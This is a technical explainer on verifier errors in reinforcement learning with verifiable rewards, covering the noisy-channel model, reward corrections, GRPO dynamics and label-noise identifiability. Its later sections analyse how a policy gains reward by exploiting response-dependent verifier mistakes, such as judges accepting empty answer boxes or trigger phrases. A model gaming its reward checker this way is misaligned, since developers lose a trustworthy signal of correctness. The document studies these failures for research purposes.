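# Verifier errors that depend on the output, and why the noisy-channel model fails

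## What is the noisy-channel model of a verifier, and what does it promise?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program, called the verifier, can check the answer. The model writes several responses to a problem, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the accepted ones more likely. Developers use RLVR chiefly for mathematics, where the verifier compares a final answer with a reference, and for programming, where it runs the code against tests. Verifiers cost far less than human marking, but they make mistakes. A common model of these mistakes, the noisy-channel model, comes from communications engineering. It treats the true mark as a message and the verifier as a noisy line that garbles the message at a fixed rate.

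### The training loop

The policy, written π, is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y and generates text by sampling from that distribution. The verifier is the automatic check that accepts or rejects each response. True correctness, R*, is 1 if the response does what the task intends and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm usually has no access to it. The verdict, R̃, is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it, and the algorithm uses R̃ as the reward.

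What the developer wants to raise is the average true correctness, V = E[R*], where E stands for the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. (Most implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence.) To raise V, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that V rises fastest. A mark of 0 or 1 has no useful slope of its own, and the policy-gradient method gets round this by differentiating the probabilities instead:

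∇V = E[R* · S], where S = ∇ log π(y | x).

The score function S gives, for each response, the direction of parameter change that makes that response more probable. The algorithm samples responses and moves the parameters along each response's score in proportion to its reward. The score averages to zero over the policy's own responses, because probabilities must sum to one and raising some lowers others. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

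The usual algorithm in this setting is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares responses to the same prompt. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round into four steps. The policy generates a group of responses to a prompt; the verifier scores them; the algorithm computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation; and it uses these advantages to take a policy-gradient step. If the verifier accepts three of eight responses, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient in that round.

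### Two kinds of mistake

A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. In the false positive, the model was asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. It copied out a different sum and then produced a long run of empty answer boxes, but a second language model acting as judge accepted the response. In the false negative, the model was asked for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, if each has a 1/5 chance of holding it. The model correctly answered 0.028672, but the reference answer was the fraction 448/15625, and a checker that required an exact match rejected the decimal.

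On 500 problems, Cai and colleagues counted 52 false negatives and no false positives for the rule-based checker, against 81 false negatives and 168 false positives for the judge model. They report the judge's false positives as 33.6%, a share of all 500 responses. In the theory, however, the false-positive rate, ρ0, is the share of *incorrect* responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate, ρ1, is the share of *correct* responses that it rejects. Not all 500 responses were incorrect, so the judge's ρ0 must be higher than 33.6%.

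### The channel

The noisy-channel model, which statisticians also call class-conditional noise, says that a verdict is true correctness flipped at random:

P(R̃ = 1 | R* = 0) = ρ0 and P(R̃ = 0 | R* = 1) = ρ1.

Cai and colleagues attach two assumptions to it. One is that the rates are fixed, whatever the prompt and whatever the response. A wrong answer that misses by a sign and a page of empty boxes have the same chance of getting through. The other is independence: once we know whether a response is correct, the flip has nothing further to do with what the policy happened to write, and hence nothing to do with the score S. They also require ρ0 + ρ1 < 1, so that the verifier accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. The margin between the two acceptance rates is

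J = (1 − ρ1) − ρ0 = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1,

known as Youden's index after William Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores correctness has J = 0.

The central identity takes one line. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability 1 − ρ1 and an incorrect one with probability ρ0, so

E[R̃ | R*] = (1 − ρ1)R* + ρ0(1 − R*) = ρ0 + J·R*.

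On average, then, the verdict is a straight-line function of the truth, with a floor of ρ0 and a slope of J. Put this into the policy gradient. Independence lets us replace the verdict by its average given R*, and the score averages to zero, which removes the floor:

E[R̃ · S] = J · E[R* · S] + ρ0 · E[S] = J · ∇V.

Cai and colleagues correctly describe the uncorrected gradient as biased, but under their own assumptions the bias affects only its length. With a verifier whose J is 0.7, the gradient points in the right direction but has 70% of the correct length. Most of the grounds for optimism under this model come from this equation. The floor disappears because every incorrect response earns the same average reward, so the policy gains nothing by exchanging one kind of mistake for another.

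### Undoing the noise

Since the average verdict is a straight line in R*, one can solve for R*. This is the backward correction. It replaces each verdict with

R̂ = (R̃ − ρ0) / J.

Cai and colleagues used ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2 in their main simulation, which gives J = 0.7. With these rates, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. Neither number is a possible value of true correctness, but the corrected rewards average to the true value, and nobody needs to know which verdicts were wrong. The verifier accepts a correct response eight times in ten, so the average reward for a correct response is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts an incorrect response once in ten, so the average for an incorrect response is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

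The two corrected rewards differ by 1/J, so as the verifier approaches chance, the rewards become very large and the updates erratic. At J = 0.1, a single flipped verdict changes the reward by ten. The correction also requires both error rates, and ρ0 is often hard to obtain.

The forward correction avoids the division. It leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies each response's score by a weight of ρ1 if the verifier accepts the response and ρ1 − 1 if it rejects it. With ρ1 = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for an incorrect one. So correct responses contribute nothing on average, and the update pushes the policy away from incorrect ones with strength J. Because the scores average to zero over the policy's responses, this is the same as pushing toward the correct ones, and the expected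 update is again J·∇V. The method needs only ρ1 because the false-positive rate affects only J, which scales the step, and adjusting the learning rate can compensate for that.

The forward weight is the raw verdict minus a constant, R̃ − (1 − ρ1), and constants drop out of the average update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant still matters in practice, because real training uses small batches, clips large updates and adds a KL penalty, none of which the averages cover. GRPO adds a related difficulty, because both corrections are linear functions of the verdict and standardising within a group undoes them. In the group of eight above, the backward correction changes the rewards to 1.286 and −0.143, but after standardisation the advantages are still +1.29 and −0.77. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the group standardisation and use the corrected rewards directly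 in the update.

In their simulation, they flipped verdicts at random while training several small models on mathematics problems. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to runs with clean rewards. The difference was largest outside mathematics, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. There the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.1% after training on clean rewards, 50.0% after training on uncorrected noisy ones, and 60.8% (backward) and 61.3% (forward) with the corrections. These results support the corrections, but the theory behind them does not easily explain the uncorrected score. If noise only shortens the step by three tenths, the uncorrected model should learn more slowly, but it should not score eleven points lower on MMLU. Part of the difference may also come from group standardisation, which the corrected runs dropped.

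Using the forward correction on a real verifier requires an estimate of ρ1. Cai and colleagues pass a random tenth of the rejected responses to a small judge model and count how many rejections it overturns. If the verifier accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, the judge re-examines 40 of the rejections. If it overturns 10, there are about 100 false negatives among the 400, and the estimate of ρ1 is 100/(600 + 100), or 14%. This calculation assumes that every accepted response is correct, which is reasonable for a strict answer checker but wrong for the judge model with 168 false positives. With a rule-based checker, the procedure raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.6% to 33.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 41.1% to 43.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The method in *Noise-corrected GRPO* also assumes random flips. It estimates the flip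 probabilities, then removes their average effect from the gradient.

### The law of motion

The identities so far concern a single update. Rad and colleagues ask whether, over a whole run, noise only delays learning or changes where it ends up. They track one quantity, the probability p that the policy answers a given prompt incorrectly.

Their argument starts from the share of responses that the verifier accepts, which under the channel is q = (1 − ρ1) − J·p. Verdicts of 0 and 1 with mean q have standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)), and this is what GRPO divides by. After standardisation, a correct response has an average advantage of J·p/σ and an incorrect one of −J·(1 − p)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ. Now let a single adjustable parameter control p through the usual S-shaped logistic curve. The expected update moves that parameter by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) times the gap,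 and p in turn responds to the parameter at a rate of p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and t counts updates. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J settles the direction of travel. If J is above zero, incorrect responses die out. If J is exactly zero, the policy has no systematic tendency to move. If J is below zero, the verifier prefers wrong answers to right ones and the policy follows it, until nearly every response is incorrect.

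When J is above zero, noise slows learning. For a prompt that the policy gets wrong half the time, the factor J/σ is 2 with a perfect verifier and about 1.41 with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, so learning is 70% as fast as it would be without noise. Rad and colleagues say that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. (Their displayed ratio of the two speeds inverts J, but their law of motion and worked figure agree with the version here.) They summarize the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that the noisy run takes longer but ends in the same place.

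The analysis also covers policies with many distinct ways of being right and wrong, which Rad and colleagues call reasoning modes. When J is above zero, the probability on correct modes concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. The probability on incorrect modes shrinks and spreads out evenly. No wrong answer can become dominant, because the channel gives none of them an advantage.

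The slogan needs some qualification even on its own terms. Late in training, the clean run's error falls in proportion to 1/t², but any false negatives slow this to 1/t. With the rates above, Rad and colleagues' formulas imply that reducing the error on a prompt to 1% takes about three times as many updates as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it to 0.01% takes nearly thirty times as many. In a run of finite length, a delay that grows without limit is hard to distinguish from a worse result. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting model. That point depends on J, so noise does change where the policy ends up, though only slightly if the penalty is weak. A prompt on which the policy never produces a correct response stays at p = 1 under any verifier, because there is no correct response to reinforce.

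### A test with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the law on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 problems, using eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. A suite of unit tests supplied the true mark, which they then flipped at random at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 updates, and they repeated every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The averages after training were as follows:

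| J | ρ0 | ρ1 | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The predicted direction of change matched the results. Accuracy rose wherever J was positive, barely moved when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. The model improved even with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs.

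The collapse was larger than the law predicts. A J of −0.1 is a weak signal and should have made the policy worse slowly, but it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability in the same number of updates that J = 0.3 needed for a gain of two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model began to write responses longer than the length limit. The training software cut these off and gave them zero reward, which would have added false negatives and pushed the real J below its nominal value. If they are right, the experiment had an unplanned source of error that depended on the response.

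Rad and colleagues interpret the two rows at J = 0.3 as a sign that false positives do more harm than false negatives, and they cite the 1/t² and 1/t rates in support. But those rates suggest the opposite, since the faster one belongs to the run without false negatives, which did worse. The law of motion can explain the difference between the runs without those rates. Early in training, with p near 0.87, J/σ is about 1.56 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives, because a verifier that rarely accepts anything has a small σ. This explanation is rough because it assumes large groups, and in a group of eight the stricter verifier would often accept nothing.

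The experiment cannot settle whether the noisier runs would eventually catch up. They were still behind after 1,410 updates, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where the curves would end. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a direct attempt to make up the loss with more compute. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with random false positives and false negatives. The accuracy gap persisted as they increased the number of responses per prompt. This counts against the practical promise that compute can make up for a poor verifier. It is weaker evidence against the law itself, in which group size affects only the random scatter around the training path, not the speed of progress along it.

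### Rates that move

The law of motion does not require ρ0 and ρ1 to stay constant. Rad and colleagues allow both to drift as the policy changes, and they take the equation to give the direction of learning at each moment. For a whole run, the model therefore promises that incorrect responses will keep declining as long as J stays above zero. But the law takes J as an input and does not describe how J changes, and Rad and colleagues held the rates fixed in their experiments.

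Cai and colleagues also acknowledge the channel's limits, calling it a "deliberately lightweight abstraction". A real verifier's errors, they accept, can depend on the response's content. For example, a stock phrase can make a judge more lenient. They then treat ρ0 and ρ1 as effective averages. The corrections still apply to those averages, but they leave a bias that depends on how strongly the verifier's errors correlate with the features of the text that the policy is learning to produce.

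## What goes wrong in the mathematics when errors depend on the response?

The equation E[R̃ · S] = J·∇V holds because a single pair of numbers, ρ0 and ρ1, describes the verifier's treatment of every response. To drop that assumption, replace the numbers with functions. Let ρ0(x, y) be the probability that the verifier accepts y when y is an incorrect response to prompt x, and let ρ1(x, y) be the probability that it rejects y when y is correct. The average verdict on a particular response is then

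E[R̃ | x, y] = (1 − ρ1(x, y))·R* + ρ0(x, y)·(1 − R*).

If both functions are constant, the model reduces to the noisy channel. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls this case random noise and contrasts it with systematic error, which depends on both the query and the output. An intermediate case, where the rates differ between prompts but are the same for every response to a given prompt, needs separate treatment.

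### Errors that depend only on the prompt

Suppose that on some programming problems the test server times out in a fifth of all runs, whatever the program, and the verifier counts a timeout as a rejection. If the tests are otherwise perfect, those problems have ρ1(x) = 0.2 and ρ0(x) = 0. The scores average to zero over the responses to each prompt separately, so the channel derivation goes through one prompt at a time:

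E[R̃ · S | x] = J(x)·∇V(x),

where V(x) is the probability of a correct response to x and J(x) = 1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x), here 0.8. Wherever J(x) is above zero, the update from that prompt points toward correct answers to it. Where J(x) is zero, the prompt teaches nothing. Egashira and colleagues give the example of a verifier that rejects every response in one domain, and they note that training on that domain can do no better than plateau.

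The guarantee does not extend to average accuracy over all prompts, because the prompts share the model's parameters. For example, raising one parameter might help on prompt A (clean gradient +1) and hurt on prompt B (clean gradient −0.5). The average is +0.25, so clean training raises the parameter. If J is 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, the noisy average is (0.1 − 0.45)/2 = −0.175, so noisy training lowers it. Errors of this kind change each prompt's weight in the average, which can matter when prompts conflict.

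Differences in error rates between prompts can make the overall false-positive rate drift. Suppose half the prompts have a false-positive rate of 0 and half have a rate of 0.4, and the policy answers half of each kind incorrectly. The overall rate is 20%. If the policy improves until it gets only a tenth of the first kind wrong, but makes no progress on the second, the overall rate rises to 33%, although no prompt's rate has changed. A rising false-positive rate therefore does not prove that the policy has learned to trigger errors.

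A wrong answer key makes the verifier's errors depend on the response, not just the prompt, even though the defect is in the prompt's record. The verifier accepts the one wrong answer in the key and rejects all others, including the correct one. Suppose the policy answers correctly 60% of the time, gives the keyed answer 5% of the time and gives other wrong answers 35% of the time. The average false-positive rate is 5/40, or 12.5%, and the false-negative rate is 100%, so J is −0.125. A channel with that J would favour all wrong answers equally. The actual gradient is that of the keyed answer's probability, so it pushes the policy toward the keyed answer and away from all others, both correct and wrong.

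### The gradient with response-dependent errors

Take a single prompt again, multiply the average verdict by the score, and average over the policy's responses:

E[R̃ · S] = E[R* · S] − E[R* · ρ1(x, y) · S] + E[(1 − R*) · ρ0(x, y) · S].

The leading piece is ∇V. The piece with ρ0 equals P(R* = 0) times the average of ρ0(x, y)·S over incorrect responses. An average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Write ρ̄0 for the average of ρ0(x, y) over the policy's incorrect responses. Since the scores sum to zero overall, P(R* = 0)·E[S | R* = 0] is −∇V, and the product of averages contributes −ρ̄0·∇V. The same steps on the piece with ρ1 give −ρ̄1·∇V and another covariance, this time over correct responses. With J̄ = 1 − ρ̄0 − ρ̄1, the total is

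E[R̃ · S] = J̄·∇V + P(R* = 0)·Cov(ρ0(x, y), S | R* = 0) − P(R* = 1)·Cov(ρ1(x, y), S | R* = 1).

The term J̄·∇V is the gradient under the noisy-channel model, with average error rates in place of constant ones. The false-positive term moves the policy toward incorrect responses that the verifier accepts more often than the average incorrect response, and away from those it accepts less often. This term grows with the share of responses that are incorrect. The false-negative term moves the policy away from correct responses that the verifier tends to reject and toward those it tends to accept. For example, if the verifier rejects correct answers written as decimals but accepts those written as fractions, the policy learns to write fractions, which does no obvious harm.

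There is a shorter way to read the covariances. The policy's overall acceptance rate is V·(1 − ρ̄1) + (1 − V)·ρ̄0, and the noisy gradient is the gradient of that quantity. Differentiating it with the product rule gives

J̄·∇V + (1 − V)·∇ρ̄0 − V·∇ρ̄1,

so each covariance is the gradient of an error rate. The policy can earn more reward by being right more often, but also by raising the verifier's false-positive rate or lowering its false-negative rate, and the noisy gradient pursues all of these at once. This changes how one should read the allowance that Rad and colleagues make for drifting rates. If the rates drift for some outside reason, the equation J·∇V still describes each update. If they drift because the policy's own responses are changing, the equation omits the part of the update that is changing them.

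In an appendix, Cai and colleagues write the same residual in a different form. They take the average of w·S, where w is the forward correction's weight, separately over correct and incorrect responses, and split each average into the product of the averages of w and S plus Cov(w, S | R*). Because w is the verdict minus a constant, this covariance equals the covariance between verdict and score within each class. Weighting each class's covariance by the probability of that class and adding gives the two terms above, though they keep the classes separate. Where the residual may be large, they recommend supplementing the correction with a tougher verifier or a model of reliability that varies with the response.

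The straight-line algebra breaks in the same way in other training objectives. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for spreading probability over many different accepted responses. They show that under constant error rates, the noisy bonus averages to ρ0 times the spread over all responses plus J times the spread over correct ones. They note that the formula does not cover errors that depend arbitrarily on the response. If the verifier accepts only certain wrong answers, all of the misplaced bonus goes to those answers.

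### When the update still raises accuracy

A small step along the noisy gradient changes accuracy in proportion to the dot product of that gradient with ∇V. Calling the two covariance terms together B, accuracy rises if

J̄·|∇V|² + ∇V·B > 0.

A positive J̄ is therefore not enough. The outcome also depends on whether moving the policy in the direction that earns more reward from the verifier's mistakes makes it less accurate, and by how much.

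Both outcomes occur in a toy policy that chooses among correct responses, errors the verifier accepts and errors it rejects. The policy's probabilities are a softmax over three adjustable parameters, one for each kind of response. The verifier accepts every correct response. The rates of change below are in percentage points per unit of training time, at a learning rate of 1.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
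|---|---|---|
| Correct / accepted error / rejected error | 50% / 10% / 40% | 20% / 60% / 20% |
| J̄ | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Change in accuracy, from J̄·∇V alone | +8.40 | +1.04 |
| Change in accuracy, actual | +9.60 | −0.16 |
| Change in accepted errors, from J̄·∇V alone | −0.72 | −1.08 |
| Change in accepted errors, actual | +0.32 | +4.32 |

In policy A, accuracy rises slightly faster than the channel predicts, because the residual also reduces rejected errors, which are the larger group. But accepted errors grow, whereas the channel predicts that they shrink. In policy B, accuracy falls even though J̄ is positive. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives an exact condition for this outcome when the verifier makes no false negatives. Reward rises while correctness falls if, at some moment, the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward errors exceeds the correctness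 gained from rising acceptance. For policy B, the loss is 1.20 points and the gain is 1.04.

*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the error pattern. It bounds the distance between the noisy and clean gradients by G·ε, where ε is the fraction of the policy's own samples on which the verifier disagrees with a perfect one, and G is the maximum length of the score. If G·ε is smaller than the length of ∇V, accuracy must rise at that step. The bound is a worst case, derived from an idealised analysis of single turns with a fixed distribution of situations. Errors approach it when the scores of the misjudged responses all point the same way, so that the mistakes add up. Random flips at the same rate only shorten the gradient. The guarantee is hard to use because a long response can have a very large score and ∇V shrinks as the policy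 masters a prompt.

Egashira and colleagues propose an easier measurement for a known trigger, such as a word that makes the verifier accept anything. They average the true advantage, computed with a perfect verifier, over the responses that contain the trigger. If this conditional advantage is positive, the trigger tends to accompany correct work, and if it is negative, rewarding the trigger reinforces poor work. The conditional advantage is only a proxy for the sign of ∇V·B, because it describes the policy's current responses and not how they will change together when training updates the parameters.

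### Why rescaling the verdict cannot help

Suppose that the backward correction uses the exact averages, ρ̄0 and ρ̄1. Its division by J̄ then gives

E[R̂ · S] = ∇V + B/J̄.

The correction restores the clean gradient to its proper length but enlarges the residual by the same factor. For policy B, with J̄ = 0.25, it multiplies both terms by four, so accuracy falls by 0.64 points per unit of time instead of 0.16. The forward correction leaves J̄·∇V + B unchanged. Cai and colleagues smooth their estimate of ρ1 over recent updates, which keeps the average rate up to date as the policy changes but does not remove the covariance terms.

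No other correction computed from the verdict alone would do better, because a correct response and an accepted error both have a verdict of 1 and would get the same reward. The verdict R̃ takes two values, so any function f of it can be written as f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]·R̃. The constant drops out, and the expected update is the noisy gradient multiplied by f(1) − f(0). A correction can therefore lengthen, shorten or reverse the noisy gradient, but cannot otherwise change its direction to match the true gradient. GRPO's advantages also depend on the other verdicts in the group, but the policy samples those responses independently, so on average an accepted response still gets one value and a rejected response another.

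Moya and colleagues show that no adjustment based only on the training record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict, policy probability and gradient. Such a guarantee would have to hold for every assignment of right and wrong that fits the verdicts. But one can swap the labels on two groups of accepted responses without changing the record, and an adjustment that suppresses errors under one labelling then suppresses correct responses under the other. The result does not apply when some labellings can be ruled out in advance, for example by someone who knows that a page of empty answer boxes is never a solution and can act on that knowledge.

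### Whose error rate is it?

Many verifiers contain no randomness at all. A program that compares two numbers gives the same verdict on the same response every time, so ρ0(x, y) is always 0 or 1. Moya and colleagues describe such a verifier by fixed sets of responses: the correct ones, the accepted errors and the rejected ones. Training never changes the sets. It changes how often the policy samples from each, and the false-positive rate is just

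ρ̄0 = P(accepted error) / P(incorrect response).

Both error probabilities depend on the policy as well as the checker. Egashira and colleagues use the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 as an example, which equals 79.637. A checker that accepts any answer within 10% of the true value would accept answers from roughly 71.7 to 87.6. If a policy's mistakes are mostly slips in the last few digits, the checker might have a false-positive rate of 90% on it. The same checker might have a false-positive rate of only 5% on another policy that loses track of the signs, because few of its wrong answers would land in that interval.

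A false-positive rate measured on one model's responses is thus, by itself, weak evidence about the rate on another model's responses, or on the same model's after training. A lower starting rate does not make a verifier safer either. When Egashira and colleagues halved an accepted interval so that it lay on only one side of the true answer, the starting rate fell but training results got worse. How far rates move with real verifiers is an empirical question. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier noise, concludes that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is not sufficient information. For checkers that compare against a reference answer, however, it treats movement in the error rate as a hypothesis, supported mainly by work outside reinforcement learning on another kind of verifier.

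### Errors that repeat

The noisy-channel model draws a new error each time the verifier checks an answer. If the policy submits a wrong answer a hundred times, the verifier accepts it less often than it would a correct one, so training favors the correct answer in the long run. But if a deterministic checker accepts the wrong answer once, it accepts it every time. More samples average out errors that are drawn anew, but when the same error repeats, they give the policy more rewarded examples of the wrong answer to learn from.

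Errors can depend on the response even when the verdicts are random. A judge model that samples its verdicts might accept a wrong answer 60% of the time if it opens with a confident phrase and 10% of the time otherwise. The error rate depends on the response, so the covariance is still present. An error can also repeat and still be hard to learn. In their stress test, Cai and colleagues fixed each flip by hashing the response, so identical text always gets the same verdict, but changing one word can alter it. Such errors share no feature beyond the average rates for each format, and a language model, which learns mostly through features that responses have in common, has little to generalise from. *Checking the Checkers* draws a similar distinction from the experimental literature, concluding that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce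 the error. It rates the evidence for this as strong in a narrow range of settings and thin elsewhere.

Repetition also affects how much information a training group contains. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that four earlier analyses treat errors as independent draws, and asks whether the errors in a real group are correlated. It uses Leslie Kish's standard formula from survey statistics, in which n observations with correlation r carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Eight verdicts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would count as fewer than two independent verdicts. Because the policy samples the responses in a group independently once the prompt is given, this correlation comes from some prompts producing more errors than others. The residual B is a separate problem that comes from differences between the responses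 to one prompt, and it can be large whether the correlation is high or zero.

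## Can the error pattern be learned from the verifier's own verdicts?

Training produces a verdict on every response the policy writes, but in general no number of verdicts is enough to determine ρ0(x, y) and ρ1(x, y). A developer who knew both functions for every response could work out from the verifier's acceptance rates which responses were correct, and the residual in the gradient would no longer be a problem.

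### One equation with three unknowns

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) defines a model's parameters as identifiable if no two settings of them imply the same probability distribution over what an observer can see. If two settings do imply the same distribution, no estimation method can distinguish between them.

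For a verifier, the unknown parameters at a response are the probability c(x, y) that it is correct and the two error rates. The observer sees only the acceptance probability, a(x, y). Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive the relation between them, which is the earlier formula for the average verdict with c in place of R*:

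a(x, y) = (1 − ρ1(x, y))·c(x, y) + ρ0(x, y)·(1 − c(x, y)).

Suppose that the acceptance probability a is 0.6. The response might have a 60% chance of being correct, with a verifier that makes no mistakes. It could also be definitely correct, with a verifier that rejects it 40% of the time (ρ1 = 0.4), or definitely incorrect, with a verifier that accepts it 60% of the time (ρ0 = 0.6). Many combinations of uncertain correctness and verifier error fit as well. Liu and colleagues give the example of an acceptance probability of 0.7. This fits a label that is definitely correct, with both error rates at 0.3. It also fits a label with a 70% chance of being correct, with error rates of 0.1 on correct labels and 0.233 on incorrect ones.

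The theory allows c to lie between 0 and 1 because the recorded features of an example may not determine its label. For a complete answer to a mathematics problem, c is 0 or 1, and running the verifier repeatedly on the same text provides a little more information. If the verdict changes between runs, the verifier must sometimes be wrong, which rules out the noise-free explanation. But a response that passes 60% of its runs may be a correct one that the verifier often rejects or an incorrect one that it often accepts.

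Menon and colleagues require ρ0(x, y) + ρ1(x, y) < 1 at every example, so that correctness always raises the chance of acceptance. This condition does not help here because both cases can satisfy it. If the response is certain to be correct and ρ1 = 0.4, any ρ0 below 0.6 works. If it is certain to be incorrect and ρ0 = 0.6, any ρ1 below 0.4 works.

### The same problem in label-noise research

Most of the theory comes from image classification, where careless annotators supply wrong labels. For a verifier, the prompt and response together correspond to the image, true correctness to the true label, and the verdict to the annotator's label. In this literature, each example x has a transition matrix T(x), whose entries are the probabilities that each true label is recorded as each possible label. With two labels, ρ0 and ρ1 determine the whole matrix.

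Researchers agree that noisy labels alone do not identify the matrix when it can vary freely from one example to the next. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* and list assumptions that others have added to make the matrix identifiable, such as constant noise rates or an upper bound on them. They also warn that one can hardly verify these assumptions from noisy data alone.

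However, verdicts can refute the noisy-channel model. If every response is either correct or incorrect and the error rates are constant, acceptance probabilities can take only two values, ρ0 and 1 − ρ1. A judge model that accepts one response in 10% of runs, another in 60% and a third in 90% does not fit the noisy-channel model. A deterministic checker's acceptance probabilities are all 0 or 1, so it fits only if it makes no mistakes, gets every response wrong, accepts everything or rejects everything. A developer can therefore find out that errors depend on the response without learning which verdicts are wrong.

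### Known cases and bounded error rates

If a verifier's error rates are constant, they can be estimated from anchor points, which are examples whose true label is certain. The verifier's acceptance rate is 1 − ρ1 on surely correct responses and ρ0 on surely incorrect ones. A developer can easily create anchors by submitting trusted solutions, then submitting the same solutions with the final answer changed. But Liu and colleagues note that this approach needs the transition matrix to stay the same across a whole distribution of examples. If errors depend on the response, an anchor gives the error rate only at that anchor. A judge might reject every altered solution and still accept the page of empty answer boxes that Cai and colleagues found.

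Menon and colleagues prove a result for error rates that vary in any way from example to example, provided that the rate at each example is the same for both labels and below one half. The more likely verdict on each example then matches the more likely true label. A classifier that learns to predict the verdicts therefore learns to predict the truth, and its excess error on the truth is at most 1/(1 − 2ρmax) times its excess error on the verdicts, where ρmax is the highest error rate on any example. At ρmax = 0.4 the factor is 5. Under this assumption, if every response is either definitely correct or definitely incorrect, a response that the verifier accepts with probability 0.6 must be correct.

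For a judge model with random verdicts, the assumption means that the judge is wrong less than half the time on every response. That is a strong claim when nobody has identified the judge's weaknesses. The assumption is even stronger for a deterministic checker, because its error rate on each response is either 0 or 1, so a rate below one half means it makes no errors.

Menon and colleagues also study noise that is heaviest on borderline examples and lighter on clear ones, and that may differ between the two labels. Under some further conditions, acceptance probabilities then rank examples in the correct order. This model reasonably describes people labelling blurred photographs, but not a judge that accepts empty boxes, because an empty box is not a borderline response.

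### Similar responses, similar errors

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that the closer two examples are, the more similar their transition matrices are. They base this on evidence that people tend to give similar-looking things the same label. They train one network to predict the matrix at each example, and penalize it by the squared difference between the matrices of near neighbours that have the same noisy label. They say, without proof, that the matrix "should be uniquely determined" given infinite data.

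Smoothness alone cannot identify the error pattern. If the verifier accepts every response in some region 60% of the time, the responses could all be correct with ρ1 = 0.4, or all be incorrect with ρ0 = 0.6. Both error functions are constant across the region, so assuming smoothness rules out neither. Smoothness helps when some labels are already known, because it lets us extend what we know about those examples to similar ones. Cheng and colleagues start from such examples. They observe that estimating the matrix usually requires some clean data from each class. When there is none, their method extracts examples with trustworthy labels from the noisy data.

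That extraction step would be risky with a verifier. If the verifier accepts an incorrect response every time, that response and those resembling it have consistent labels, so a procedure that looks for consistent labels could select these accepted errors as its clean examples. Labels from a trusted outside check avoid this problem, but each label directly shows only whether one response is correct.

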